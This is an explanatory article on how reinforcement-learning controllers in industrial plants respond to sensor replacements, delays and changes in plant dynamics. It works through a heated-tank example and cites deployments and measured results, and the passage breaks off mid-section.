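# Keeping learned industrial controllers reliable when sensors or plant dynamics change, and how adaptive control relates to reinforcement learning

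## Industrial control loops and the controllers trained to run them

An industrial controller is a device or program that keeps a quantity in a plant, such as temperature or liquid level, near the value its operators want. Engineers use "plant" to mean whatever is being controlled, from a single tank to a whole gas-treatment unit. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rules that controllers follow. Over roughly the last decade, some have trained controllers instead, mostly with reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards actions that score better.

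Training fits a learned controller to one plant with one set of sensors, but both change. Technicians replace transmitters, pumps wear, contractors rebuild a heat exchanger during a shutdown, or the feedstock comes from a new source. Adaptive control, a much older part of control engineering, addresses the same problem with controllers that adjust their own parameters during operation, using an update law that engineers specify in advance.

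### The feedback loop

A tank of liquid with an electric heater is an example of an industrial control loop. A sensor measures the temperature and sends a reading to the controller. The controller computes a command from the difference between that reading and the setpoint, which is the temperature the process needs, as entered by an operator. An actuator carries out the command. Here the actuator is the heater's power supply, but elsewhere it is usually a valve or a motor. The tank warms or cools a little, the sensor sends another reading, and the cycle repeats every second or every minute, for years.

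Feedback is useful because it corrects for disturbances even when nobody has identified their cause. If someone leaves a door open and the tank cools, the temperature reading falls and the controller increases the heater power. But the controller responds to the reading, which may differ from the actual temperature. If the sensor reads high, the controller will hold the tank steadily too cold while the operator's screen shows about the right temperature.

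The most common rule inside the controller is PID (proportional-integral-derivative). It adds a term proportional to the present error, a term for the accumulated error, and a term for the error's rate of change. The accumulated term is there to remove the small permanent offset that a purely proportional rule tends to leave. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, traces PID to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. According to Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, PID still dominates the control of single variables but needs good tuning, which is hard on a complicated plant or one whose behaviour varies over time.

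Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit mathematical model of the process. At each step, the controller predicts the effects of various sequences of control moves over the next minutes or hours and picks the sequence that best meets its objective within the plant's limits. It applies only the first move, then repeats the calculation with new readings. This suits units where many variables affect one another. Bloor and colleagues list its weaknesses as the computing load when some choices are discrete, the handling of uncertainty, and strongly nonlinear processes.

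### Layers of control

A large site has thousands of control loops, which engineers arrange in layers. The bottom layer consists of local loops, mostly PID, each holding one flow, level or temperature at its setpoint. The supervisory control layer above determines those setpoints. Industry often calls the model-based controllers at this level advanced process control (APC), and MPC is the usual example. Some sites add a real-time optimization layer, which searches for the most profitable operating point.

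In *From Automation to Autonomy*, Kah-Ming Chai of Yokogawa (2026) counts the controllers of one global mining company across more than 30 sites: 3,000 regulatory controllers at the base, 1,500 discrete controllers, 100 advanced process controllers (some using model predictive control, others fuzzy logic or neural networks) and 10 real-time optimizers. There are about thirty regulatory controllers for each advanced one, so most of what keeps a plant steady is still very simple.

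The safety instrumented system is separate from the control system and doesn't optimize anything. It normally has its own sensors, logic and shutoff valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. If pressure gets too high, for example, it might close the feed and open the vent. Yokogawa describes its CENTUM VP control system as connecting to a safety instrumented system, emergency shutdown equipment and fire protection, which is a fairly typical arrangement. A learned controller belongs in the control system, usually with limits on its commands and a simpler fallback controller ready to take over.

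On the control side, RL can work at the regulatory level or the level above it. Many of the regulatory applications that Bloor and colleagues survey keep the PID controller and use RL to tune it, or build the PID structure into the policy. At the higher level, RL can choose economic setpoints while an MPC below enforces the constraints. In some plants, the learned controller moves the valves directly. Chai recommends Yokogawa's RL method for processes that APC cannot fully control or that operators still run by hand. Operators at ENEOS Materials ran a distillation column this way before RL took over its valves.

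### What reinforcement learning adds

Most RL terms map easily onto the control loop. The state is the plant's full condition at a given moment, which is enough to predict what happens next for a given action. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the controller as readings. An action is a command to an actuator or a lower loop, and the reward is a number that scores each step. Training produces the policy, which maps observations to actions and is often a neural network.

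A controller's observations can leave out much of the plant's state. A distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, as Bloor and colleagues point out, and plants don't install enough instruments to measure them all.

Control engineers tend to count costs where RL researchers count rewards, but one is just the other with the sign flipped. Bloor and colleagues write the plant as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

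where x is the state, u the action and d the disturbances and uncertain parameters. The aim is a policy that minimizes the expected sum of costs over time, with each step's cost reflecting things like setpoint error and energy use. Their toy version is a process with a few coarse levels of temperature and concentration. From medium temperature, the action "high coolant" leads to low temperature nine times in ten, and one time in ten a disturbance leaves the temperature where it was. A fixed list of moves would go wrong the first time that happened. A policy copes, because it specifies an action for whichever state comes up.

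RL finds a policy by trying actions, recording how well they work, and adjusting. It needs no closed-form equations for the plant, which is most of its appeal in messy processes. Control engineers take offset-free setpoint tracking and guarantees of closed-loop stability for granted, but Bloor and colleagues note that standard RL formulations do not inherently provide either. Engineers have to add these properties or demonstrate them some other way.

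The training samples can come from a simulator, recorded data or the live plant. A policy can make millions of mistakes in a simulator without harming the plant, but it will also fit the simulator's errors. Recorded data come from the real process but cover only what the operators did, and good operators tend to avoid the more informative conditions. Training on the live plant avoids both problems, but it is slow, and an exploratory action can spoil product or do worse damage.

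Real projects combine these approaches. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), an issue of a refining trade magazine, describes a lifecycle for Yokogawa's method in which a data-driven simulator is built from two years of process history, a policy is trained on it with RL, and engineers then deploy the policy on site. For its training service, Yokogawa asks customers to supply either an actual machine or a simulator, and warns that the result varies with the equipment and data quality. Bloor and colleagues describe another approach for batch bioprocesses, in which the policy trains at length on an approximate model and then continues training on the true process, so that it can adjust to the model's errors.

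That last route raises the question of when learning stops. A frozen policy keeps the same parameters after deployment. It still responds to every reading, but it will respond to a given set of inputs next year as it does today, so engineers run the same policy they tested. A policy that keeps learning updates its parameters from new experience. It may adapt as the plant changes, but it may also learn something bad when few staff are there to notice, and last month's test results no longer fully describe how it behaves.

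### Trained controllers in today's plants

Until recently, an RL controller in a chemical plant was a special project. In a Japanese-language release, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), Yokogawa announced that version R7.02 of CENTUM, its main control system for large plants, would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. According to the title, R7.02 supports "AI control" and has "AI estimation" built in.

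Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) gives the fullest description of AI control, which it identifies as reinforcement learning. According to the article, the function runs as a block inside the field control station, which also executes the ordinary loops, and operators follow it from their usual screens much as they would a PID controller. AI estimation is a software sensor that infers a concentration or a product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. These details deserve some caution because AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles and no person reads them before publication. Describing AI control as reinforcement learning does fit Yokogawa's own usage, since the company already sold an "AI control" licence for its smaller controllers as part of its reinforcement learning range.

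The possible reach is wide. AZoRobotics' *Yokogawa to Release OpreX Universal Autonomous Control System R1.01* (2026), a reprint of a company announcement, reports that Yokogawa has supplied about 31,000 CENTUM systems in 120 countries over more than fifty years. That figure includes every system ever supplied, so it doesn't show how many will run R7.02 or how many of those will switch on AI control.

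A larger single deployment came a year earlier at Fadhili, a gas plant that the energy company Aramco runs in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reported on 29 October that several RL agents were in service there, jointly controlling acid gas removal. In this stage, an amine solution strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas, and steam then regenerates the solution. The agents use an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it, and evaluated them before connecting them to the plant's CENTUM VP control system to keep the existing safety functions. The rollout took three phases, each extending the optimization to further sections of the unit.

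In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by around 5 percent, with fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa, the vendor, reported these figures before the detailed evaluation was complete and gave no baseline for the comparison. It also did not state whether the agents keep learning in service. It defines the kind of AI it is selling as robust enough to handle, "to a certain extent, situations that it has not previously encountered", but that does not establish how well the agents would cope with a new transmitter or a rebuilt compressor.

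### Two kinds of change

A distribution shift is any difference between the conditions a controller was trained on and the conditions it operates in. An unusually hot summer can cause one even when the plant itself has not changed. Most problems for trained controllers, however, come from changes in the equipment, and it helps to sort these by where they enter the control loop.

In an observation change, the plant stays the same but the sensor readings change. For example, a thermocouple ages and reads two degrees high. A technician swaps a pressure transmitter for one with a different range, and nobody updates the scaling. A new flowmeter smooths its signal more heavily than the old one, so each reading arrives a few seconds late. Moving a temperature probe half a metre down the pipe is also an observation change.

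In a dynamics change, the sensor readings are as accurate as before, but the plant responds differently to the same command. Some of these changes are drifts over weeks or years. Fouling builds up in a heat exchanger, so a given flow of steam delivers less heat, a valve begins to stick, or a catalyst loses activity. Other changes are sudden, such as fitting a larger pump impeller during a shutdown. Switching to a heavier crude oil is effectively sudden too.

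Observation changes and changes in plant dynamics need different repairs. Recalibrating a sensor corrects an observation change but does nothing for a fouled heat exchanger. One event can also cause both kinds of change, since an overhaul that replaces a pump will often replace the flowmeter next to it.

### A small example plant

All of this fits in a plant small enough to work through by hand. Take the heated tank again and sample it once a minute. Let x(k) be the temperature's deviation from the setpoint at minute k, in degrees, and y(k) the sensor's reading of that deviation. Let u(k) be the heater command, counted from the power that just holds the tank at the setpoint, so that a negative u means less heat than usual. The tank obeys

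x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 0.1u(k)

The 0.9 says that with the heater at its usual power, a tenth of any deviation disappears each minute. The 0.1 says that one extra unit of heater command adds a tenth of a degree by the next minute. (Hold that extra unit indefinitely and the tank settles one degree warmer.)

Suppose RL has trained a policy on this tank, and that near the setpoint it acts like

u = −8y

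With an accurate sensor, y = x, so the next deviation is 0.9x − 0.8x = 0.1x, a tenth of the current one. A tank two degrees too warm is 0.2 degrees too warm after one minute and 0.02 after two. Without the policy, at constant heater power, the fall from 2 degrees to 0.2 takes about 22 minutes. The formula holds only near the setpoint because further out the heater reaches full power or switches off entirely, and no policy can exceed those limits.

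The gain of −8 depends on the choice of reward. If the reward penalized only the squared deviation, the best policy would be u = −9y, which removes the whole deviation in one minute. If it also includes a small penalty for heater effort, so that the total penalty each minute is x² + u²/728, the standard calculation for linear plants with quadratic penalties gives a long-run optimal gain of exactly −8. Perfect training would produce the same gain. The calculation uses both the 0.9 and the 0.1, and it assumes that y equals x.

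An observation change breaks that assumption. For the thermocouple that reads two degrees high, y = x + 2. A dynamics change alters one of the plant's coefficients. Better insulation raises the 0.9, and a heater that has lost half its output lowers the 0.1 to 0.05. If the policy is frozen, the −8 does not change.

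## How a sensor or machinery change affects a trained controller

The readings that a policy receives depend on the plant's state through everything that stands between the process and the controller: the probe, the transmitter, any filter, and the scaling in software. Write all of that as one function, y = h(x). With f for the plant's response and π for the policy, the closed loop is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(h(x(k))))

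Training adjusted π until this expression scored well for a particular f and h. If a technician changes h or a contractor changes f, the loop behaves differently even though π's parameters haven't changed. A simulation in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) isolates the sensor's effect by letting h drift while the physics stays fixed. The controller regains its tracking by correcting its model of the sensor.

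In the example tank, let b be the effect of one unit of heater command (0.1 at training time). Let c be how far the reading moves when the true temperature moves by one degree (1 for an accurate sensor). The policy u = −8y then gives

x(k+1) = (0.9 − 8bc) x(k)

Each minute, the deviation is multiplied by the number in brackets, which control engineers call the closed-loop pole. The trained loop has a pole of 0.1. The closer the pole is to 1, the more slowly the temperature returns to the setpoint. If the pole is negative, the temperature crosses the setpoint every minute, and if it is above 1 or below −1, the deviation grows. b and c affect the pole only through their product, so a sensor that reads double and a heater that delivers double have the same effect on stability.

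### The offset that feedback hides

With the thermocouple that reads two degrees high, the loop becomes x(k+1) = 0.1x(k) − 1.6, which settles at x = −1.78. The pole is still 0.1, so the loop does not oscillate. The screen shows the tank as 0.22 degrees too warm when it is actually 1.78 degrees too cold.

Adding integral action, say a further term of −2 times the running sum of past readings, keeps the loop stable (its poles are 0.5 and 0.6). But the sum keeps changing until the reading is exactly zero, so the loop can come to rest only at y = 0, which means x = −2. Integral action normally removes a steady error, but with a sensor offset of d, it brings the reading to the setpoint and leaves the true temperature wrong by d, so the reading no longer shows any sign of the error.

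A PID controller does the same, and so does any predictive controller that brings its reading to the setpoint. SA Instrumentation & Control's *Loop signatures 21* (2024) gives the first law of process control as "you cannot control if your measurement is incorrect", but its author finds that technicians still try to fix everything by tuning. No setting of P, I or D will correct the temperature error in this tank. The operator finds out about it from a laboratory sample, a second thermometer or a customer's complaint.

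Sensor bias and slow drift account for more than a quarter of the faults in one type of unit that controls airflow into a building's rooms, according to *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021).

### Re-ranging and stale scaling

Suppose the tank's setpoint is 100 °C and its transmitter covers 0 to 200 °C. To gain accuracy, a technician narrows the span to 50 to 150 °C, but the control system still converts the signal with the old limits. The reading is still 100 at the setpoint, but it is 102 one degree above it. The measured deviation is therefore twice the true one (y = 2x), and the pole moves from 0.1 to −0.7. A tank that starts 2 degrees too warm is 1.4 degrees too cold after one minute and 0.98 too warm after two. It takes seven minutes to get within a tenth of the original deviation, instead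 of one. The operator sees these oscillations at twice their true size.

The loop becomes unstable when 0.9 − 0.8c reaches −1, at c = 2.375. Above that value, the swings grow until the heater alternates between full power and off. A reading that shrinks does less damage. At c = 0.5, the pole is 0.5 and the loop is slow but stable. If the technician had chosen 0 to 150 °C instead, the sensor would have read 133 at the setpoint, which combines an offset with a gain error.

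PID loops have the same problem. In Control Global's *Effect of Measurement Span on Loop Performance* (2016), the process-control columnist Greg McMillan explains that halving the measurement span doubles the loop's gain. If the PID gain was already close to its maximum, an engineer must then halve it, or the loop may oscillate, perhaps only at low production rates. In an example from Inst Tools, re-ranging raises the apparent process gain from 0.75 to 1, so the controller's gain must be cut to three quarters of its previous value. A textbook passage on the site Technocrazed notes an important exception, which is that a digital transmitter reporting in engineering units sends the same number whatever its range, so the controller's gain needs no correction.

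Correct scaling matters more for a neural policy because the policy has no single gain to turn down. Most commercial PID controllers use stored range limits to convert each reading to a percentage, as Control Guru describes. Neural policies commonly have an equivalent step that subtracts the average of the training data and divides by its spread. Those constants describe the old sensor, so they no longer apply once it is replaced.

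Updating the scaling automatically can be worse. Suppose temperature deviations had a spread of 2 degrees during training but only 0.5 degrees over a quiet month in service. If software recomputes the scaling from that month, the policy's input becomes four times as large for the same temperature. The pole moves to −2.3 even though no hardware has changed.

### Noise, lag and timing

A policy with a gain of −8 also multiplies noise by 8. Random sensor errors with a standard deviation of half a degree make the heater command vary with a standard deviation of 5 units, and they disturb the true temperature by about 0.4 degrees. The operator sees a noisy trend and a heater that keeps changing its output. If the actuator is a valve, the extra movement wears it out, which Control Global's *Signal filtering* gives as one reason to filter. Because the noise enters through the sensor reading, it can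 sometimes be corrected there. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) describes a simulated flow-control task in which a fixed filter between noisy sensors and an unchanged controller brought the controller's penalty score to within about 4 percent of a standard RL baseline's.

Filters add lag, however. Suppose the new transmitter smooths its signal so much that each reading arrives a minute late. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) defines an observation delay in just this way, as a policy acting on a state that the plant has already left. For the tank,

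x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − 0.8x(k−1)

Trying a solution of the form z to the power k gives z² − 0.9z + 0.8 = 0. The two roots are complex, with a modulus (their size, which now plays the part of the pole) of √0.8, or 0.89. The temperature swings with a period of about six minutes and the swings shrink by roughly a tenth each minute. That is stable, but the deviation takes about 21 minutes to shrink to a tenth. With no controller at all it takes 22, so the delay has cancelled nearly the whole benefit of the policy. (A pure delay is a harsh case. An ordinary first-order filter with the same average lag gives a modulus of 0.67.)

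The trend chart can be badly misleading here because smoothing also shrinks the swings it shows. Control Global's *Measurement Attenuation and Deception Tips* (2014) describes a biochemist who pulled a temperature sensor partway out of its pocket in a bioreactor, was delighted by the smoother trend, and decided to run every batch that way. At another site, engineers moved temperature sensors from molten polymer into blocks of metal. The charts looked better, but customers complained about the product. Spare parts can cause the same problem. One supplier's transmitters came with 1.2 seconds of damping by default, and a compressor shut down whenever someone fitted a replacement at night or on a weekend. Setting the damping to 0.2 seconds prevented the shutdowns.

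In *Practical Process Control Part 12*, King's rule of thumb is to retune a conventional loop if a filter adds more than 10 percent to the dead time (the wait before a control move has any effect on the reading) or more than 20 percent to the lag. King also warns that a technician may adjust a filter inside the field transmitter without the control room knowing. Staff there would then not know to check whether the loop needs retuning.

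Upgrading the control system may change the sampling interval. In King's example, upgrading a Honeywell system lengthens the scan interval from 0.33 to 2 seconds, and a filter that had removed 90 percent of the noise then removes only about 50 percent. The interval also affects the policy. If the tank's controller acts every two minutes instead of every minute, the heater holds each command for longer, the tank obeys x → 0.81x + 0.19u from one action to the next, and the pole becomes −0.71. At three minutes the pole is −1.44 and the loop is unstable. A policy that takes in several past readings has a further problem, because the difference between two successive readings now covers a different length of time.

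Coarse resolution makes the reading move in steps. If the tank's sensor rounds to whole degrees, the policy does nothing until the deviation reaches half a degree, then abruptly removes 8 units of heat. The operator sees a flat line with occasional jumps and a heater that runs in bursts. Control Global's filtering article says modern 16-bit input cards have largely ended this problem, but wireless transmitters that report only after the value has moved by a set amount can bring it back. Control Global's *Measurement Dynamics Recommendations Tips* discusses the kicks these transmitters cause in a PID controller's output.

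### Moved, missing and added sensors

Moving a probe changes which part of the process it measures. Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, include the sensor positions in the observation function h, so moving a sensor changes h. In their simulations, even slight shifts hurt the performance of policies trained for fixed positions. Moving a probe further down a pipe adds a delay equal to the extra distance divided by the flow speed, so the delay grows when production slows. A probe behind a baffle gives a smoother signal that doesn't represent the vessel, as Control Global's *When is Reducing Variability Wrong?* notes. In both cases, the displayed signal may look normal or even better than before.

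Removing a channel is harder to handle for a neural policy than for a PID loop, which uses only one reading. The network takes a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, so the missing input needs a substitute value. Zero might represent an exactly average reading after scaling, and the last good value becomes less accurate over time. If the last good value is held, the operator would see a flat line for that channel and perhaps some odd commands when conditions move away from that value. A new channel has no use until someone retrains the policy to use it. If adding it shifts the positions of the other inputs, the policy will misread them, for example by treating a pressure as a temperature.

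### Changes in the plant itself

With accurate readings, the same arithmetic shows how the frozen policy copes with a different tank.

| Change | Tank now obeys | Pole, or modulus of the roots | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater 30% stronger | 0.9x + 0.13u | −0.14 | A very slight overshoot |
| Heater worn to half output | 0.9x + 0.05u | 0.5 | Slower recovery and larger heater commands |
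| Better insulation | 0.95x + 0.1u | 0.15 | Almost the same recovery |
| Tank run half full, same heat loss | 0.81x + 0.19u | −0.71 | Ringing |
| One minute of extra dead time | 0.9x(k) + 0.1u(k−1) | 0.89 | Slow swings, about six minutes long |

The time constant of the half-full tank (roughly, how long it takes to respond) has halved, even though nobody has modified any equipment. The old policy is now far too forceful for it.

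These figures describe how deviations die away if u is still measured from the correct holding power, which it may not be after a change. If the setpoint is 40 degrees above the surroundings, the original tank needs 40 units of heat to stay there, but the better-insulated one needs only 20. A policy that still adds its corrections to 40 settles about 2.4 degrees too hot. Integral action would remove this error because the plant has changed but the sensor is still accurate.

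Wear often changes the form of a plant's dynamics rather than just a coefficient. A sticking valve, for example, stays put through several small changes of command and then jumps. If the controller has integral action, the operator typically sees a slow, regular cycle that no disturbance explains, with the command ramping up and down while the flow moves in steps. Lowering the controller's gain tends to slow the cycle without ending it.

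New equipment can change many parts of the control problem at once, including the actuator limits and the set of useful actions. A policy trained on a plant with one boiler has no output for controlling a second. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems as constantly changing, through gradual efficiency losses and added components, and each change may require an updated simulator and a retrained policy.

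Conventional controllers are also vulnerable to these changes. According to the *Process/Industrial Instruments and Controls Handbook, 5th Edition*, an aggressively tuned PID loop is in danger when its dead time or gain rises by 25 percent, or its largest time constant falls by 25 percent. By that standard, the tank's policy is fairly tolerant as long as its readings arrive on time.

### Two changes that each pass a test

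Suppose the plant fits the stronger heater in spring and the slower transmitter in autumn. The heater alone moves the pole to −0.14, which is harmless. The transmitter alone gives a modulus of 0.89, which is poor but stable. Together they give

z² − 0.9z + 1.04 = 0

with a modulus of 1.02. The loop is unstable.

Without the delay, the loop stays stable with a heater up to 2.375 times as strong as the original. With a minute's delay the limit falls to 1.25 times, and the new heater is 1.3 times as strong. Each change was tested with everything else as it had been in training, so the tests did not show that the new transmitter reduces the margin available for a stronger heater. If the transmitter had used the gentler first-order filter, the modulus would have stayed at 0.67 and the loop would have been stable with both changes.

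The failure also develops slowly. Swings that grow by 2 percent a minute take about 35 minutes to double. During a twenty-minute acceptance test, a swing of 0.2 degrees would grow to 0.3, which an engineer might easily mistake for noise.

Simulated robots show a similar pattern. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that combining changes in dynamics, timing and other parts of the loop did more harm than any one change alone, even for the strongest policies they had trained to be robust.

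### Why a better sensor can make control worse

Now suppose that the slow transmitter was there from the start, and RL trained the policy with it. A good policy can work around a known delay if it also receives its own previous command. From the old reading and that command it can work out the present temperature, 0.9y(k) + 0.1u(k−1), and multiply the result by −8:

u(k) = −7.2y(k) − 0.8u(k−1)

With the slow transmitter, this policy again cuts the deviation to a tenth of its value every minute. Then a technician installs a fast transmitter that has no delay and is better in every specification. The policy still corrects for the old one-minute delay, so it counts the effect of its last command twice. The loop's equation becomes z² + 0.62z − 0.72 = 0, which has a root at −1.21, so the loop is unstable. The temperature alternates between the two sides of the setpoint, and the swings grow by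 about a fifth every minute.

Classical control has long had the same problem. A Smith predictor uses a model of the plant to compensate for dead time, and Veronesi notes in *Performance Improvement Of Smith Predictor Through Automatic Computation Of Dead Time* that errors in the modelled dead time can make it unstable. On the International Society of Automation's blog, McMillan adds that both Smith predictors and MPC perform worse when the model's dead time is too long than when it is too short. An overestimate of just 20 percent can cause rapid oscillations. Fitting a faster sensor without updating the model makes the modelled dead time too long.

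For learned controllers, the closest evidence comes from *Mind the Execution Gap* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which delayed a simulated walking robot's actions instead of its readings. Controllers trained with a fixed two-step delay scored 512 at that delay and only 118 with none. Controllers trained on random delays scored 896 with none, so the harm seems to come from fitting one particular delay. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025), a controller built to handle delayed readings, and trained on delays that varied from 0 to 20 steps, did better when the delays became shorter, which is consistent with that explanation.

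Bias works a little differently, because its effect depends on whether the reward was based on the true temperature or the sensor reading. If the simulator scored the policy on the tank's true temperature while the sensor read two degrees high, the policy learned to subtract two degrees. With an accurate sensor, it then holds the tank 1.78 degrees too hot. If the reward was based on the faulty reading, the policy learned no correction, and an accurate sensor brings the tank to the correct temperature.

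Switching to a less noisy sensor is the mildest case. A policy trained on noisy readings tends to be cautious, and it stays more cautious than necessary when the readings are clean.

Operators can't reliably tell from the trend chart which of these has happened. Control Global's article on measurement deception also describes a phosphorus furnace whose pressure transmitter was replaced with a much faster one. Trips and blown electrode seals became less frequent, but the rougher-looking trend worried the operators. The plant had kept the old transmitter as an indicator, and its trend showed that the pressure had in fact become steadier.

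### What a neural policy adds

So far the policy has been a single gain of −8, and any fixed controller with that gain would have behaved the same way. A real neural policy is harder to deal with, for a few reasons.

One is extrapolation. The −8 describes the policy near the setpoint, where training supplied plenty of data. Many networks consist of units that output zero below some threshold and a straight line above it, so the whole network is made of flat pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that the outermost pieces continue forever. A network may therefore fit a curve closely within the range of its training data but move steadily away from it outside that range. If the policy limits its output to the heater's range, the command sticks at one end instead. A sensor change can push the policy's input outside the training range while the plant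 is in an ordinary state. With the re-ranged transmitter, for example, a true deviation of 6 degrees arrives as 12.

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) proves that even for a linear plant and a linear controller, a standard RL method does not extrapolate to new starting states unless training explored enough. The method improves the controller's response only in directions the plant moved in during training.

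Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues point out in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that a trained policy returns an action in every situation, even one entirely unlike its training. A PID controller does too, but an engineer can work out on paper what it will do at a given reading.

Correlated inputs are a separate problem, and one that I think gets too little attention in plants with many sensors.

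Suppose the tank has two thermometers that always agreed during training. The rules u = −4y₁ − 4y₂ and u = −20y₁ + 12y₂ then produce identical commands and rewards, so training does not favour either one. (Independent noise in the two sensors would favour the even split.) If the first thermometer later reads two degrees high, the tank settles 0.9 degrees too cold under the even rule and 4.4 degrees too cold under the lopsided one, which is more than twice the sensor's error. A network with fifty related inputs can be lopsided in a great many ways, none of which show up in normal operation.

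Finally, the trained controller has no explicit model to inspect. An engineer can compare the gain and dead time in an MPC model with a new plant test and see which is out of date, but a policy trained by RL may contain no such figures. The engineer can nudge each input in turn and record how the command changes, which would recover the −8, but that result holds only at the operating point tested.

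An explicit model still takes work to maintain. Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues note in *Towards Self-Driving Processes* that even well-tuned industrial controllers deteriorate as the process drifts, and that identifying a new model can take two weeks or more, with deliberate disturbances that interrupt production. Having a model also doesn't guarantee that a controller will fail less severely. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) tested learned policies and model predictive control (MPC) on a drone whose dynamics differed from those the controllers assumed. Both kinds of controller crashed on some of the fast manoeuvres when they set the thrust of each rotor directly. When they commanded total thrust and turning rates instead, and left the individual rotors to a lower-level control loop, both completed every manoeuvre with modestly larger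 errors.

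## What has been measured when conditions differ from training

Engineers have published few figures from real equipment on how much performance a trained controller loses when conditions change. The clearest come from a factory heating network in Darmstadt, Germany, where a university team ran an RL controller in a simulator and then on the real installation. A simulator never matches its plant exactly, so the controller met new dynamics and new readings together. It might face much the same after an overhaul, although nobody replaced a sensor or rebuilt a machine between these runs.

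### A heating network in Darmstadt

The network supplies the ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Its heat comes from a gas boiler and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to produce both heat and electricity. A storage tank lets the factory make heat when electricity prices are favourable and use it later. Fixed rules normally determine which units run. Lademann and colleagues describe an RL controller that made this choice instead, every three minutes, while the existing controls still ran the pumps, valves and local temperature loops. If a second tank, used as a buffer, became too hot or too cold, the fixed rules took over until its temperature was back in range.

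The team trained the policy in a simulator they had calibrated against the real network. In a two-day check, the simulated totals were within 6 percent of the measured totals for electricity and 5 percent for gas. The table compares the rules with the RL controller over 90 simulated days and three real days.

| | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
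| Temperature deviation below target (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time of the heat and power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, RL cut the operating cost by 18 percent and kept the temperature slightly closer to its target. On the real network, operation cost 4 percent more than under the rules, and the temperature deviation was about three times as large. Emissions stayed slightly lower than under the rules, and the heat and power units ran almost as long at a stretch as under the rules, which they had not done in simulation.

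Three days is a short trial, though. The engineers reproduced the same heat demand and electrical load for both controllers, but they could not choose how warm the tanks were at the start. A controller that starts with warm tanks can use heat that isn't counted in its costs, and three days leave little time for that advantage to even out. Expressing the cost per kilowatt-hour helps, but probably doesn't remove the effect. The cost of the rules differed by 0.5 ct/kWh between the simulator and the real network, so a gap of 0.3 ct/kWh between the two controllers may mean very little. The temperature result is harder to dismiss, because the rules scored 1.1 K in both settings while RL went from 0.9 K in the simulator to 3.5 K on the real network.

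The policy behaved similarly in both settings. It kept the storage tank constantly in use, switching often between charging and discharging, and left the second heat and power unit off. The loss therefore probably came from how the real network responded to those commands. It isn't clear which part of the simulator was wrong. Calibration put several of its parameters at the edge of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements.

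### Drift that barely affected a building

Changed readings can also do almost no harm. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated 20 building zones, each with a carbon dioxide sensor, for 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller boosted a zone's ventilation if the latest reading was at least 1,000 parts per million (ppm). An "oracle" controller applied the same rule to the true concentration, which is available only in a simulation. The first controller's decision counted as wrong when it differed from the oracle's.

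The sensors drifted in a random walk, with upward and downward steps equally likely. The controller made wrong decisions 2.6 percent of the time at the nominal drift rate of 6 ppm a day, and 7.0 percent of the time at eight times that rate. If the daily steps are independent, a typical sensor at the higher rate would be off by about 260 ppm at the end of the month, a large error compared with the threshold of 1,000 ppm.

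Yet the zones spent 0.2 percentage points less time above 1,000 ppm than under the oracle. Energy use rose by 0.3 percent, and comfort fell by less than 0.1 on a 100-point scale. These small differences are meaningful because ventilation did affect comfort, which scored 73.3 with no boosting and 84.3 under the oracle. Even the heaviest drift removed less than 1 percent of that benefit.

Saad Saoud gives several reasons. Unnecessary boosts and missed ones partly cancelled out. The air also responds slowly, with a time constant of 45 minutes, so one wrong quarter-hour has little effect. And many of the wrong decisions came when the concentration was close to the threshold, where it matters less which choice the controller makes. (Smoothing the readings made the decisions worse, because it added lag.)

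These results apply only partly to a learned controller. In a building that responds slowly, brief mistakes by any controller would have little effect, and random errors would still tend to cancel. But this controller was a hand-written threshold rule with one input and two possible commands, so errors that left the reading on the same side of 1,000 ppm had no effect on its command. A neural policy that sets a valve position can respond to every error on every input, and the response may be out of proportion to the error, as with the lopsided two-thermometer rule that turned a two-degree error into 4.4 degrees.

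The drift was also of a mild kind. It had no preferred direction, so errors in different zones went in different directions. Saad Saoud warns that a lasting calibration bias, such as a badly ranged transmitter produces, may do more damage to a threshold controller, but did not test this.

### False readings under a learned policy

Xu and colleagues did test a learned policy, but with much cruder faults. They trained an RL controller to keep simulated buildings between 19 and 24 °C in a Californian August. Then, with a fixed probability in each simulated minute, they replaced the temperature reading with a random value between 10 and 40 °C.

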